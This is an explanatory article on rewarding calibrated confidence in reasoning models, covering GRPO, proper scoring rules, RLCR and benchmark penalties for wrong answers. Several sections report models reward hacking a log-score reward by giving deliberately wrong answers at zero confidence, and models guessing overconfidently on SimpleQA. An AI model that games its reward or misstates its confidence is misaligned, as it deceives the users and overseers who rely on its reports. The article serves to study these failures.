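# Rewarding calibrated confidence, use of evidence and recovery from errors in reasoning models

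## What current training rewards, and the four qualities it leaves out

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a chain of reasoning before it answers. Its trace is that written reasoning plus any searches or tool calls it makes along the way. Developers mostly train and rank these models on whether the final answer is correct. This score is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but a lucky guess scores the same as a careful derivation, and a wrong answer offered at "30% sure" gets the same zero as one stated without qualification.

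In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (August 2026), Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford examined which habits of reasoning go with correct answers. They end by asking that future training and evaluation reward four qualities: calibrated confidence, claims grounded in evidence, domain knowledge that fits the question, and recovery from reasoning that has gone wrong. How much difference this would make depends on what the current reward already encourages, which is more than it might seem.

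### How a right answer becomes a training signal

A language model first learns to predict text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. All later training is called post-training. It includes imitation, in which developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers. It also includes reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers, a scorer assigns each one a number, and an optimizer adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

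For questions with checkable answers, the scorer can be a short program. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents an open post-training recipe, named this setup reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The model earns a fixed reward (1 in most later work) if the program finds the answer correct, and 0 otherwise. The program compares the final answer to a math problem with a known one, or runs code against tests. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) describes this 0/1 reward as the standard choice for training reasoning models.

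*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a well-known example. The researchers trained a first version, R1-Zero, with only two rewards, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format. They did not constrain the content of the reasoning. During training, accuracy on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The researchers also considered learned reward models for reasoning tasks but decided against them because they had seen such models lead to reward hacking, in which training raises the measured reward without producing what the reward was meant to encourage. The choice of a crude 0/1 reward was therefore partly deliberate, since a program that compares two numbers is difficult to fool.

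Some current rewards work differently. The finished R1 went through a later stage that added learned rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains research agents on written reports, which a language model scores from 0 to 4 on each criterion of a rubric. But correctness is still the usual starting point for questions with a definite answer.

A reward of 1 is not very informative by itself, since the question may have been easy. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each reward with others for the same question. The model answers the question many times (64 in that work, 16 in the training of R1), and the checker scores every trace. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the advantage, and it works as a push on the trace's tokens.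 If the push is positive, the optimizer makes those tokens more probable; if it is negative, less probable. Under a pure correctness reward, every token in a trace receives the same push.

(An older method, PPO, estimates the expected reward with a second network about as large as the model itself. GRPO's group average does that job for much less memory. Both methods also limit how far a single update can move the model.)

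### Five traces on one question

Suppose a model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5, but not by both. There are 33 multiples of 3, 20 multiples of 5, and 6 numbers that are multiples of both. Subtracting 6 from each count leaves 27 and 14, so the answer is 41. The model produces five traces.

| Trace | Reasoning | Answer | Stated confidence | Reward | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
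| Sound | Counts correctly and removes the overlap from both lists | 41 | 95% | 1 | +0.82 |
| Lucky | Miscounts the lists as 32 and 21; the two errors cancel | 41 | 95% | 1 | +0.82 |
| Repaired | Removes the overlap once, gets 47, notices the mistake and fixes it | 41 | 80% | 1 | +0.82 |
| Doubtful | Removes the overlap once and stops | 47 | 30% | 0 | −1.22 |
| Overconfident | Adds 33 and 20 and ignores the overlap | 53 | 99% | 0 | −1.22 |

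The average reward is 3/5, or 0.6. Three rewards lie 0.4 above it and two lie 0.6 below, so the average squared distance is (3 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36)/5 = 0.24, and the standard deviation is √0.24 ≈ 0.49. Dividing each reward's distance from the average by the standard deviation gives 0.4/0.49 ≈ +0.82 for the correct traces and −0.6/0.49 ≈ −1.22 for the wrong ones.

The push a trace receives depends on how the other traces in its group scored. If only one of the five had been right, the average would have been 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, so the correct trace would have received +2.0. A lucky guess therefore gets its largest push on the questions the model usually fails. If all five had been wrong, every push would have been zero, and the update would not have distinguished a trace that stated 30% confidence from one that stated 99%. Bay and Yearick (2026) derive the general case in *GRPO,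 Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. With k correct traces in a group of G, the standard deviation is √(k(G−k))/G. The size of the whole update scales with this number, so it is largest when the group splits evenly and zero when the traces are all right or all wrong.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) argues that dividing by the standard deviation gives questions unequal weight according to their difficulty, and its variant, Dr. GRPO, omits this step. The five pushes would then each be either +0.4 or −0.6. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. Both changes affect how efficiently a model learns, but with the same 0/1 reward, neither would separate the sound trace from the lucky one.

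### Differences that leave the reward unchanged

The table's last column has only two values. The sound, lucky and repaired traces all get +0.82, even for the tokens of the repaired trace's failed first attempt. The doubtful and overconfident traces both get −1.22, which also applies to the doubtful trace's correct counts of 33, 20 and 6. Answering "I don't know" would have received −1.22 too, because it earns 0 just as a wrong answer does, as Damani and colleagues point out.

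Such training can still teach a model something about reasoning, because the updates accumulate over many traces. Without the division by the standard deviation, the average update follows the gradient of the model's probability of success. Two miscounts rarely cancel out, so across thousands of samples miscounting will mostly accompany wrong answers, and the optimizer will discourage it without anyone having labelled a miscount. The training misses flaws that cause few wrong answers.

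Multiple-choice questions are an obvious place to find flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer. *ContextRL* (2026) describes a physics problem with pictures of two pairs of magnets. The model misread the first pair as a north pole facing a south pole, which would attract, when the picture showed two south poles, which repel. It still picked the right option. This can also happen on longer problems. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) describes a trace that starts with a correct analysis, makes serious errors when listing the cases, and still ends at the correct answer.

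Stated confidence is a harder problem than flawed steps. If the model gives its confidence after its answer, a 0/1 reward for correctness is the same whether it writes 30% or 99% after answering 47. The reward therefore gives the model no incentive to state its confidence honestly, and averaging over more samples does not change this.

Fixing the count raised the reward from 0 to 1, so RLVR already encourages successful recovery from errors. However, it gives the same reward for repairing an error as for never making it. It also encourages use of evidence and domain knowledge to the extent that they change final answers. The criticism that current training "leaves out" the four qualities is therefore strongest for calibration and weakest for recovery, with the other two in between.

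### Scoring the answer or the steps

RLVR uses an outcome reward, which scores only the final answer. A process reward scores the steps that led there. *DeepSeekMath* tried both with GRPO. In its process version, a trained model scores each step of each trace, and GRPO normalizes the scores across the group. A token's advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability, is the sum of the normalized scores for its own step and every later one.

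Suppose the three steps of the repaired trace have made-up normalized scores of +0.5 for the counting, −1.5 for settling on 47 and +0.8 for the repair. The repair tokens then get +0.8, and the mistake tokens get −1.5 + 0.8 = −0.7. The counting tokens get 0.5 − 1.5 + 0.8 = −0.2, a slight penalty for sound work because of the mistake that came after it. Even so, these values give much more information than assigning +0.82 to every token.

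The drawback is that someone or something has to judge the steps. *AudioRSI* (2026), a paper on models that reason about sound, argues that careful analysis scores no higher than a lucky guess under an outcome reward. It lists the usual fixes as hand-written process rewards and outside LLM judges (language models that label or score another model's output). An LLM judge brings back the risk that led DeepSeek to prefer a plain checker.

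### The four qualities

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it answers a hundred questions at 70% confidence, about seventy of those answers should be correct. One trace is therefore not enough to establish calibration. The doubtful trace looks honest, but its 30% confidence is far too low if the model is right on nine in ten of the answers it gives at that level.

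Hedging is easy to mistake for calibration. A model that opens every answer with "I may be wrong, but" expresses doubt without telling the user which answers to doubt. Nyandwi and colleagues label the two separately. "Uncertainty acknowledgment" is any expression of doubt or confusion, while "confidence calibration" requires certainty to match the strength of the reasoning. The second label differs slightly from the statistical meaning of calibration, which compares confidence with how often answers are correct. By their standard, the lucky trace is overconfident at 95%, even though its answer is correct.

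A claim is grounded when it is supported by evidence the model has in front of it, such as the prompt or a retrieved document. Suppose a user supplies a company report that misprints annual revenue as $4.1 million instead of $4.7 million. A model that answers $4.1 million and cites the report is wrong, but its answer is grounded. If it instead answers $4.7 million from memory and claims to have read that figure in the report, the answer is correct but ungrounded. The magnet trace is a real example of a correct but ungrounded answer, since it relied on something the picture did not show.

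Knowledge alignment concerns whether the model brings the right facts and framework for the question's domain. Suppose two spacecraft approach each other, each at 0.6 times the speed of light as measured from a station between them. Ordinary addition suggests that each crew would measure the other ship approaching at 1.2 times the speed of light, but special relativity gives about 0.88. The first answer uses the wrong physics, yet it would pass a check on grounding or arithmetic because the numbers are copied correctly from the prompt and added correctly.

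Recovery means reaching a correct result after an error, whereas self-correction only means revising an earlier step. The repaired trace contains both. A model that reaches 41 and then changes its answer to 47 has corrected itself but made its answer worse. Recovery can also occur without self-correction, which makes it harder to reward. Nyandwi and colleagues define their recovery rate as accuracy among traces with at least one detected failure, and they list "lucky guess" as a failure. The lucky trace would therefore count as a recovery, although the model corrected neither miscount.

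The list of four varies slightly even within their paper. The discussion section, which addresses process rewards in particular, lists recognition of missing information where the conclusion lists recovery. The grouping was not entirely new either. In September 2025, *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) introduced SeekBench, a benchmark for agents that answer questions by searching, built around groundedness, recovery and calibration. SeekBench leaves out domain knowledge and defines two of the shared terms differently. Recovery means getting from poor search results to clear and sufficient evidence, or to a correct answer. Calibration means answering when the evidence is good enough and holding off when it is not, and it doesn't involve stating a percentage. A search agent could therefore do well on SeekBench and still be very poor at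 putting a number on its own reliability.

### Putting a number on calibration

Two measures of stated confidence are common in this literature. One is the Brier score, the squared difference between the confidence and the result, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The sound and lucky traces each score (0.95 − 1)² = 0.0025, the repaired trace scores 0.04, and the doubtful one scores 0.09. The overconfident trace scores 0.99² = 0.98, which is most of the total, and the average over all five is 0.22. The Brier score distinguishes 30% confidence in a wrong answer from 99%, but it doesn't distinguish the sound trace from the lucky one. Their scores would differ only over many questions, if lucky reasoning at 95% confidence produced many wrong answers.

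Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. Three of the five traces fall in the top bin, with an average confidence of 96.3% and an accuracy of 66.7%, a gap of 0.297. The repaired trace and the doubtful trace are each alone in a bin, with gaps of 0.2 and 0.3. The ECE is (3 × 0.297 + 0.2 + 0.3)/5, or about 0.28. Five answers are far too few for a reliable estimate, so this example only shows how the calculation works.

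A model can achieve a low ECE without helping the user tell which answers to trust. If the model had attached 60% to all five answers, its confidence would have matched its accuracy exactly and the ECE would have been zero. The Brier score would have been 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.22 above, even though the 0.22 includes the penalty for a wrong answer given at 99%.

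## Theory: when a score makes honest confidence the best policy

A 0/1 reward gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right therefore has an expected reward of p, so any guess with a chance above zero beats abstaining on average. For example, a blind guess at a stranger's birthday has an expected reward of about 1/365.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech prove a general version. Suppose a model doesn't know the right answer, but knows that the grader gives 1 to at least one response on a finite list and 0 to every abstention. The responses' chances of being right then add up to at least 1, so at least one response has a positive chance and therefore a higher expected score than any abstention.

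The proof assumes nothing about how the model works. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues noted in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), the preprint of the same work, that a model with a search engine has the same incentive to guess whenever the search doesn't answer the question.

### A penalty that sets a threshold

Some exams discourage guessing by subtracting marks for wrong answers. India's JEE has done this, as have earlier versions of the American SAT. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is p − (1 − p)L.

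Kalai and colleagues choose the penalty L = t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence above which the model should answer. Answering pays when

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) > 0.

Multiplying by 1 − t gives p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t > 0. The two pt terms cancel, which leaves p > t.

For a threshold of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5/0.5 = 1. For 0.75 it is 0.75/0.25 = 3, and for 0.9 it is 0.9/0.1 = 9. The 2026 paper gives the same three figures. The 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, which must be an error, since a penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds. A threshold of 0 means no penalty, which is ordinary 0/1 grading.

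The doubtful trace from the previous section answered 47 at 30% confidence. Suppose 30% is the true chance that this answer is correct. With t = 0.5, answering has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so the model should abstain. With t = 0.2, the penalty falls to 0.25 and the expected score is 0.3 − 0.175 = 0.125, so the model should answer.

A grader can get the same effect by giving credit for abstention: 1 for a right answer, t for "I don't know" and 0 for an error. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t turns this version into the penalty version, so the same responses are best under both. (GRPO's normalization would even give both versions identical pushes.)

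Someone still has to choose the threshold, and the choice should depend on how much harm a wrong answer would do. In two examples from Kalai and colleagues, a wrong expansion of an acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for an elevator. They want graders to state the scoring in the question itself. A single threshold also teaches a model only to separate answers above it from answers below it. With t = 0.75, a model gains nothing by learning to tell answers that are 80% likely to be correct from answers that are 99% likely, since it should give both.

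### From thresholds to a stated confidence

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids choosing a single threshold by having the model output a confidence and averaging the reward over every threshold between 0 and 1.

If the stated confidence is q, the answer counts as given for each threshold t below q and as an abstention for each t above q. Multiplying the penalty version by 1 − t means that a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0. Averaged over all thresholds, a right answer earns q − q²/2 and a wrong one −q²/2. Doubling both gives 2q − q² and −q².

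Now let c be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Both results fit the formula

R = c − (q − c)²,

which is correctness minus the Brier score. Damani and colleagues use this reward in their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). A model trained with it is in effect taking the threshold test at every level at once, and the number that leads to the right decision at every level is the true chance of being right.

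Their Theorem 1 makes this precise in two parts. For any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance p. Among answers with honest confidence, the likeliest one earns the most. Both follow from one line of algebra. The answer is right with probability p and earns 2q − q², or wrong with probability 1 − p and earns −q², so the expected reward is

p(2q − q²) − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)².

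The term (q − p)² is zero only at q = p, which proves the first part and shows that honest confidence has an expected score of p². The second part follows because p² rises with p. The formula also implies a slightly stronger result than the theorem states. Misstating confidence cannot raise an answer's expected score above its own p², so the answer most likely to be correct, given with honest confidence, beats every other combination of answer and confidence.

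Suppose a model gives the answer 41 a 60% chance of being correct and 47 a 30% chance. If it states its confidence honestly, answering 41 has an expected reward of 0.36 and answering 47 has 0.09. Claiming 90% confidence in 41 lowers its expected reward to 0.27. Claiming 70% lowers it only to 0.35, so the incentive against small misstatements is weak.

RLCR rewards a guess with honest confidence more than "I don't know". An abstention earns 0, while a guess with a 10% chance of being right, stated with 10% confidence, has an expected reward of 0.01. A model that maximizes this reward always answers, and it is up to the user to ignore the answers it marks as unlikely.

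Once the model has written 41, that answer is either right or wrong, so it may be unclear what p means. Damani and colleagues note in a footnote that a predictor with limited information or computing power can still be uncertain about a settled fact. In practice, p is the share of right answers among cases that the model cannot tell apart. "Right" here means that the checker accepts the answer, so if the answer key contains errors, the best policy is to predict the key, including its errors.

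### Why the log score can favor a wrong answer

The Brier score is one of many proper scoring rules. Another is the log score, which gives a penalty of −ln q for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. It penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. The penalty for a wrong answer is 4.6 at 99% confidence and 9.2 at 99.99%, and it has no upper limit. This seems useful if the aim is to stop confident falsehoods.

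However, adding the logarithmic score to correctness with equal weight gives the model a reason to be wrong on purpose. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right and the model reports that honestly, it earns 1 + ln 0.5 = 0.31 if right and ln 0.5 = −0.69 if wrong, which averages −0.19. The model would do better by giving an answer it knows to be false and stating 0% confidence, which earns 0.

| True chance, stated honestly | Expected reward with Brier | Expected reward with log score |
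|---|---|---|
| 0% (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 27% | 0.07 | −0.31 |
| 50% | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 65% | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.64 | 0.30 |
| 95% | 0.90 | 0.75 |

With the log score, the expected reward falls until the chance of being correct reaches about 27%, then rises, returning to zero near 65%. Below that break-even point, a deliberately wrong answer earns more on average than an honest attempt. The log score is still proper, because honest confidence maximizes the expected reward for any given answer, but it doesn't ensure that the answer most likely to be correct has the highest expected reward.

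Damani and colleagues give a general condition for avoiding this. Let λ be the reward for a correct answer, and let S(q, 1) and S(q, 0) be the penalties for stating q when right and when wrong. An honest answer with chance p then has an expected reward of

W(p) = λp − [p · S(p, 1) + (1 − p) · S(p, 0)].

For the likeliest answer to win, W must never fall as p rises. Suppose p rises slightly while the stated confidence stays put. The expected reward then changes at the rate λ − [S(p, 1) − S(p, 0)]. Moving the stated confidence to match the new p adds nothing at first order, because honest confidence was already at the peak. So the condition is

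S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p from 0 to 1.

When a model reports low confidence, a proper scoring rule penalizes a correct answer more than a wrong one. The reward for correctness must be at least as large as the difference between the two penalties, so that a wrong answer never earns a higher total score than a correct one.

For the Brier score the difference is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so a correctness weight of 1 is just enough. With half that weight, the honest expected reward would be p² − p/2, which is negative below 50%, so a bounded score can also fail if correctness counts for too little. With no correctness term, a deliberately wrong answer at 0% confidence earns the same reward as a correct answer at 100%. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier term alone, it ended up giving empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence.

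For the log score the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite weight satisfies the condition. A larger weight still helps. At a weight of 5, the break-even chance drops from 65% to about 2%. If the stated confidence is limited to between 1% and 99%, the difference cannot exceed ln 99, or about 4.6, so a weight of 4.6 is enough.

Damani and colleagues built a toy task to test whether a model in training finds this loophole. The model saw between zero and five draws from five options with unknown probabilities and had to predict the next draw. With the log score, it soon learned to give an invalid answer at 0% confidence on nearly every question. Its accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE) were both 0. With the Brier score, it reached 34.4% accuracy and an ECE of 0.02.

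The loophole was easy to find in the toy task because the prompt offered the option of giving the invalid answer with confidence 0 if the model was really unsure. On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, the log-score model didn't collapse and reached 59.5% accuracy, against 62.1% with the Brier score. The incentive was probably there too, because a third of the training questions had both relevant paragraphs removed, and honest answers to those can rarely have had a 65% chance of being correct. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), which extends the theory to correctness rewards that vary with confidence, reports this kind of reward hacking on practical datasets. Still, a model may train for a long time without exploiting the loophole.

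### The five traces under RLCR

The table below applies the RLCR reward to the five traces on counting the multiples of 3 or 5. The pushes leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, as Damani and colleagues did in training.

| Trace | Answer | Stated confidence | Push under 0/1 reward | RLCR reward | Push under RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 41 | 95% | +0.40 | 0.9975 | +0.62 |
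| Lucky | 41 | 95% | +0.40 | 0.9975 | +0.62 |
| Repaired | 41 | 80% | +0.40 | 0.96 | +0.58 |
| Doubtful | 47 | 30% | −0.60 | −0.09 | −0.47 |
| Overconfident | 53 | 99% | −0.60 | −0.98 | −1.36 |

RLCR now gives the two wrong answers very different rewards. When the whole group is wrong, RLCR also favors the traces that stated low confidence, while a 0/1 reward gives no update.

Nothing similar happens among the right answers. The reward depends only on the checker's verdict and the stated confidence, so the lucky trace and the sound one tie, both at 95%. The repaired trace ranks below them only because its stated confidence is 80%.

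Over many questions, a model that can recognize when its counting is unreliable would learn to state lower confidence in the resulting answers. This helps the user, but it doesn't improve the counting beyond what the correctness term would have done anyway.

The same is true of evidence. The company report mentioned earlier misprints revenue of $4.7 million as $4.1 million. A model that answers $4.7 million from memory, falsely cites the report and states 95% confidence scores 0.9975. A model that faithfully quotes the report's $4.1 million with the same confidence scores −0.90. A confidence score therefore doesn't specifically reward grounding or recovery, so a developer who wants either has to reward it separately.

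### Calibrated but uninformative

Confidence of 60% on all five traces would have been perfectly calibrated but no help in deciding which to trust. A model that gives every answer the same confidence lacks discrimination, which means higher confidence on right answers than on wrong ones.

The Brier score covers both, and a standard formula, the Murphy decomposition, separates them. Group the answers by stated confidence. Then

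Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty.

Reliability measures miscalibration as the average squared gap between each group's stated confidence and its accuracy, so lower is better, despite the name. Resolution measures discrimination as the average squared gap between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy. Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate, and stated confidence can't affect it.

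Here are three imaginary models that each answer 100 questions and get 60 right:

| Model | Stated confidence | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score | Average RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 60% on all 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Sorted | 90% on 50 (45 right), 30% on 50 (15 right) | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Inflated | 99% on 50 (45 right), 60% on 50 (15 right) | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

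The flat and sorted models both have an ECE of zero, so ECE doesn't distinguish them. The inflated model has an ECE of about 0.2, yet it separates strong answers from weak ones exactly as well as the sorted model does. A user who knew how it was miscalibrated could recover accurate probabilities by reading "99%" as 90% and "60%" as 30%, but no such conversion could make the flat model separate strong answers from weak ones.

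AUROC is a common measure of discrimination alone. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The flat model scores 0.5, which is chance level, and the other two both score 0.81.

RLCR does reward discrimination, since the sorted model scores 0.09 more per question than the flat one. But it can only encourage a model to report differences it can detect. If the model can't tell which of the 100 questions it is more likely to get right, then 60% is the honest confidence for each, and the flat model fully satisfies Theorem 1. Kalai and colleagues make a related point about models that have only learned to predict text. By their measure of calibration, a model that assigns equal probability to every possible text is perfectly calibrated, even though it has learned nothing about the language.

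Tests by Damani and colleagues produced a misleadingly good result of this kind. Their model trained on correctness alone stated a confidence between 85% and 100% on almost every question. It looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, because the questions were easy enough for it to get about 90% right, which matched its usual confidence. It was no better at judging its own answers there than elsewhere.

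### The best policy and the trained model

Theorem 1 identifies the policy with the highest expected reward, but it doesn't guarantee that training will reach that policy. An optimizer can only compare traces that the model actually produces, and if the model starts out writing 99% after every answer, those traces have little variation in stated confidence.

The optimizer can also distort the incentive. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) shows that GRPO's division by the standard deviation pushes models toward overconfidence, even when the reward is a proper scoring rule. Suppose every trace in a group gives the same answer, such answers are right 80% of the time, and half the traces have a stated confidence of 79% and half 81%. Without this division, the 81% traces receive 0.008 more reward under RLCR than the 79% traces when the answer is right, and 0.032 less when it is wrong. The loss is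 four times the gain but happens a quarter as often, so the two cancel on average and the model's confidence stays at the calibrated value of 80%.

Dividing by the standard deviation makes both gaps the same size. The updates then push the model toward higher confidence on 80% of the questions and equally hard toward lower confidence on only 20%, so its confidence drifts upward, away from the honest number. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* finds that the updates are approximately unbiased without the division.

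*AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on agents that forecast events, tests this by training the model GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division, once with the Brier score as the reward and once with the log score. Under both rewards, the division made both scores progressively worse, while accuracy stayed about the same. In the Murphy decomposition, most of the damage is in reliability and little is in resolution. The models still ranked outcomes about as well as before, but they stated probabilities that were too extreme, like the inflated model above. Whether training with a proper score produces honest probabilities therefore depends partly on an optimizer setting that is separate from the score.

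## Measurements of released models: how benchmarks score guessing, doubt and sources

The practical effect of the incentive to guess depends on how many of the benchmarks developers compete on use 0/1 scoring. Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks and found that nine give essentially no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gives only a little.

The ten benchmarks come from four leaderboards. Stanford's HELM Capabilities combines two multiple-choice exams (MMLU-Pro and GPQA), a mathematics test (Omni-MATH), an instruction-following test (IFEval) and WildBench, which uses real user chats. The Open LLM Leaderboard uses three of these and adds BIG-Bench Hard, the hardest level of the MATH set of competition problems, and MuSR, a test of multistep reasoning. The other two leaderboards each report one benchmark: SWE-bench (2,294 software problems) and Humanity's Last Exam (2,500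 expert-level questions).

WildBench is the exception. Its LLM judges score each response out of 10. Under their instructions, a response that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way gets 3 or 4, and a fair response with factual errors or hallucinations can get 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" therefore gets some credit, but probably less than a plausible answer with a mistake in it.

Kalai and colleagues chose these benchmarks for their influence, so "nine out of ten" describes the headline tests of mid-2025, not benchmarks in general. They point out that some of the hundreds of evaluations in HELM's full collection do accept "I don't know". In one question, a Christian and a Muslim both run from the scene of an explosion, and the model is asked who likely planted the bomb. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. But a sample of headline tests suits their argument,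 which is about the scores that developers try to raise. Google, for example, reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on several of the ten or on closely related tests.

### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA contains 4,326 short factual questions, such as which years a particular Mexican politician was vice president. Its grader sorts responses into right, wrong and not attempted. Kalai and colleagues ran two small OpenAI models on it, first without mentioning the scoring and then with an instruction to make their best guess because only correct answers earn credit.

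| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |

In the first comparison, o4-mini scores almost five points higher on accuracy, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. OpenAI's earlier figures, from 2025, show the same pattern. GPT-5-mini abstained on about 52% of questions and got 26% wrong, while o4-mini abstained on 1% and got 75% wrong, so accuracy was about 22% for GPT-5-mini and 24% for o4-mini.

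The third row of the table shows that GPT-5-mini could to some extent tell which questions it was likely to get wrong. When told to guess, it answered an extra 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by only 5.8 points. Roughly one in eleven of the extra answers was therefore right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave when it was free to abstain.

Even so, more than half of the answers GPT-5-mini gave were wrong. With a penalty of 1 for each error, it scores below zero, so it would have scored higher by never answering.

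### Putting the penalty in the question

Tests normally apply error penalties after the model has answered, so the model can't adjust its answers to how strictly each question is scored. Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring in the question, which they call an "open rubric". The same question can then be asked with several different penalties. A good model should guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain more often as the penalty rises.

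They tested this on SimpleQA with four frontier models of the time and penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They described the scoring to the models as partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentive as the penalties. They also wanted to know whether an open rubric would make developers more willing to adopt a technique that reduces hallucination. The technique was a simple consistency check in which the model answers twice, compares the answers, and abstains if they disagree.

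| Model | Accuracy, scoring not mentioned | Same, with check | Score at penalty 1, not mentioned | Score at penalty 1, stated | Stated, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered accuracy for every model, so developers judged on accuracy have a reason not to use it. When the penalty was stated, the check raised every score. Stating the penalty also raised scores without the check, most of all for Grok 4, which went from 0.02 to 0.22 with no further training. The models mostly abstained more as the stated stakes rose, as the proposal requires.

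At penalty 0, Kalai and colleagues also report a gain of 0.01 or 0.02, but they had to use a different check. Abstaining is pointless when errors carry no penalty, so the model picked the better of its two answers instead. The comparison therefore shows that a developer can adapt a technique to a known rubric, but not that one fixed technique helps under every rubric. The experiment also involved no training, so it can't show what a model would learn from open rubrics.

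### Can models judge their own chances?

An open rubric only works if the model has some idea of how likely it is to be right. The four models responded to the penalties, but not nearly enough, and without the check they all scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9. A negative score at penalty 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers the model gave were correct, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%.

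A program that replies "I don't know" to everything scores 0, and would rank ahead of four of the strongest models of early 2026 at the two higher penalties. Kalai and colleagues consider negative scores a useful way to detect overconfidence, and they want results reported across a range of penalties. Those results would make it clear when a program never answers, because it would score 0 even when wrong answers carry no penalty.

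Models can also abstain too often. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 37% to 46% when it was told to guess, so by default it was withholding correct answers to about nine questions in every hundred, along with many more wrong ones. A user may well prefer a guess they can check in a few seconds, but probably not one they can't check.

This is also why it is hard to say who should set the penalty. Kalai and colleagues leave the choice to the test's writer. They concede that real users rarely attach a threshold to a question, so a test without a stated rubric is closer to ordinary use in that respect. A model could follow the instruction "answer only if you are 75% sure" very well and still misjudge the stakes when someone asks about a drug dose. Their scheme also does not account for answers like "I would guess 41", which is often the most helpful answer.

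### Have leaderboards changed?

There is reason to doubt that leaderboards would switch. Kalai and colleagues quote the 2025 edition of Stanford's annual AI Index, which found that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction". Models taking Humanity's Last Exam already have to state their confidence, and Scale AI, which runs the exam's leaderboard, reports a calibration error and calls it important but still ranks models by accuracy.

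But some prominent scores have since begun to penalize errors. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a "net score" that gives 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis combines several tests into one ranking, its Intelligence Index. Version 4.0 of the index dropped MMLU-Pro and two other accuracy tests and added AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalizes errors, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* now lists AA-Omniscience as one of nine evaluations in the index. A separate Artificial Analysis index includes multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam with an added option to decline to answer.

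The net score and AA-Omniscience adopt half of the proposal. Each uses a single penalty for wrong answers relative to the credit for right ones, whereas an open-rubric test would vary the penalty and show the model which one applies.

### How recent models score

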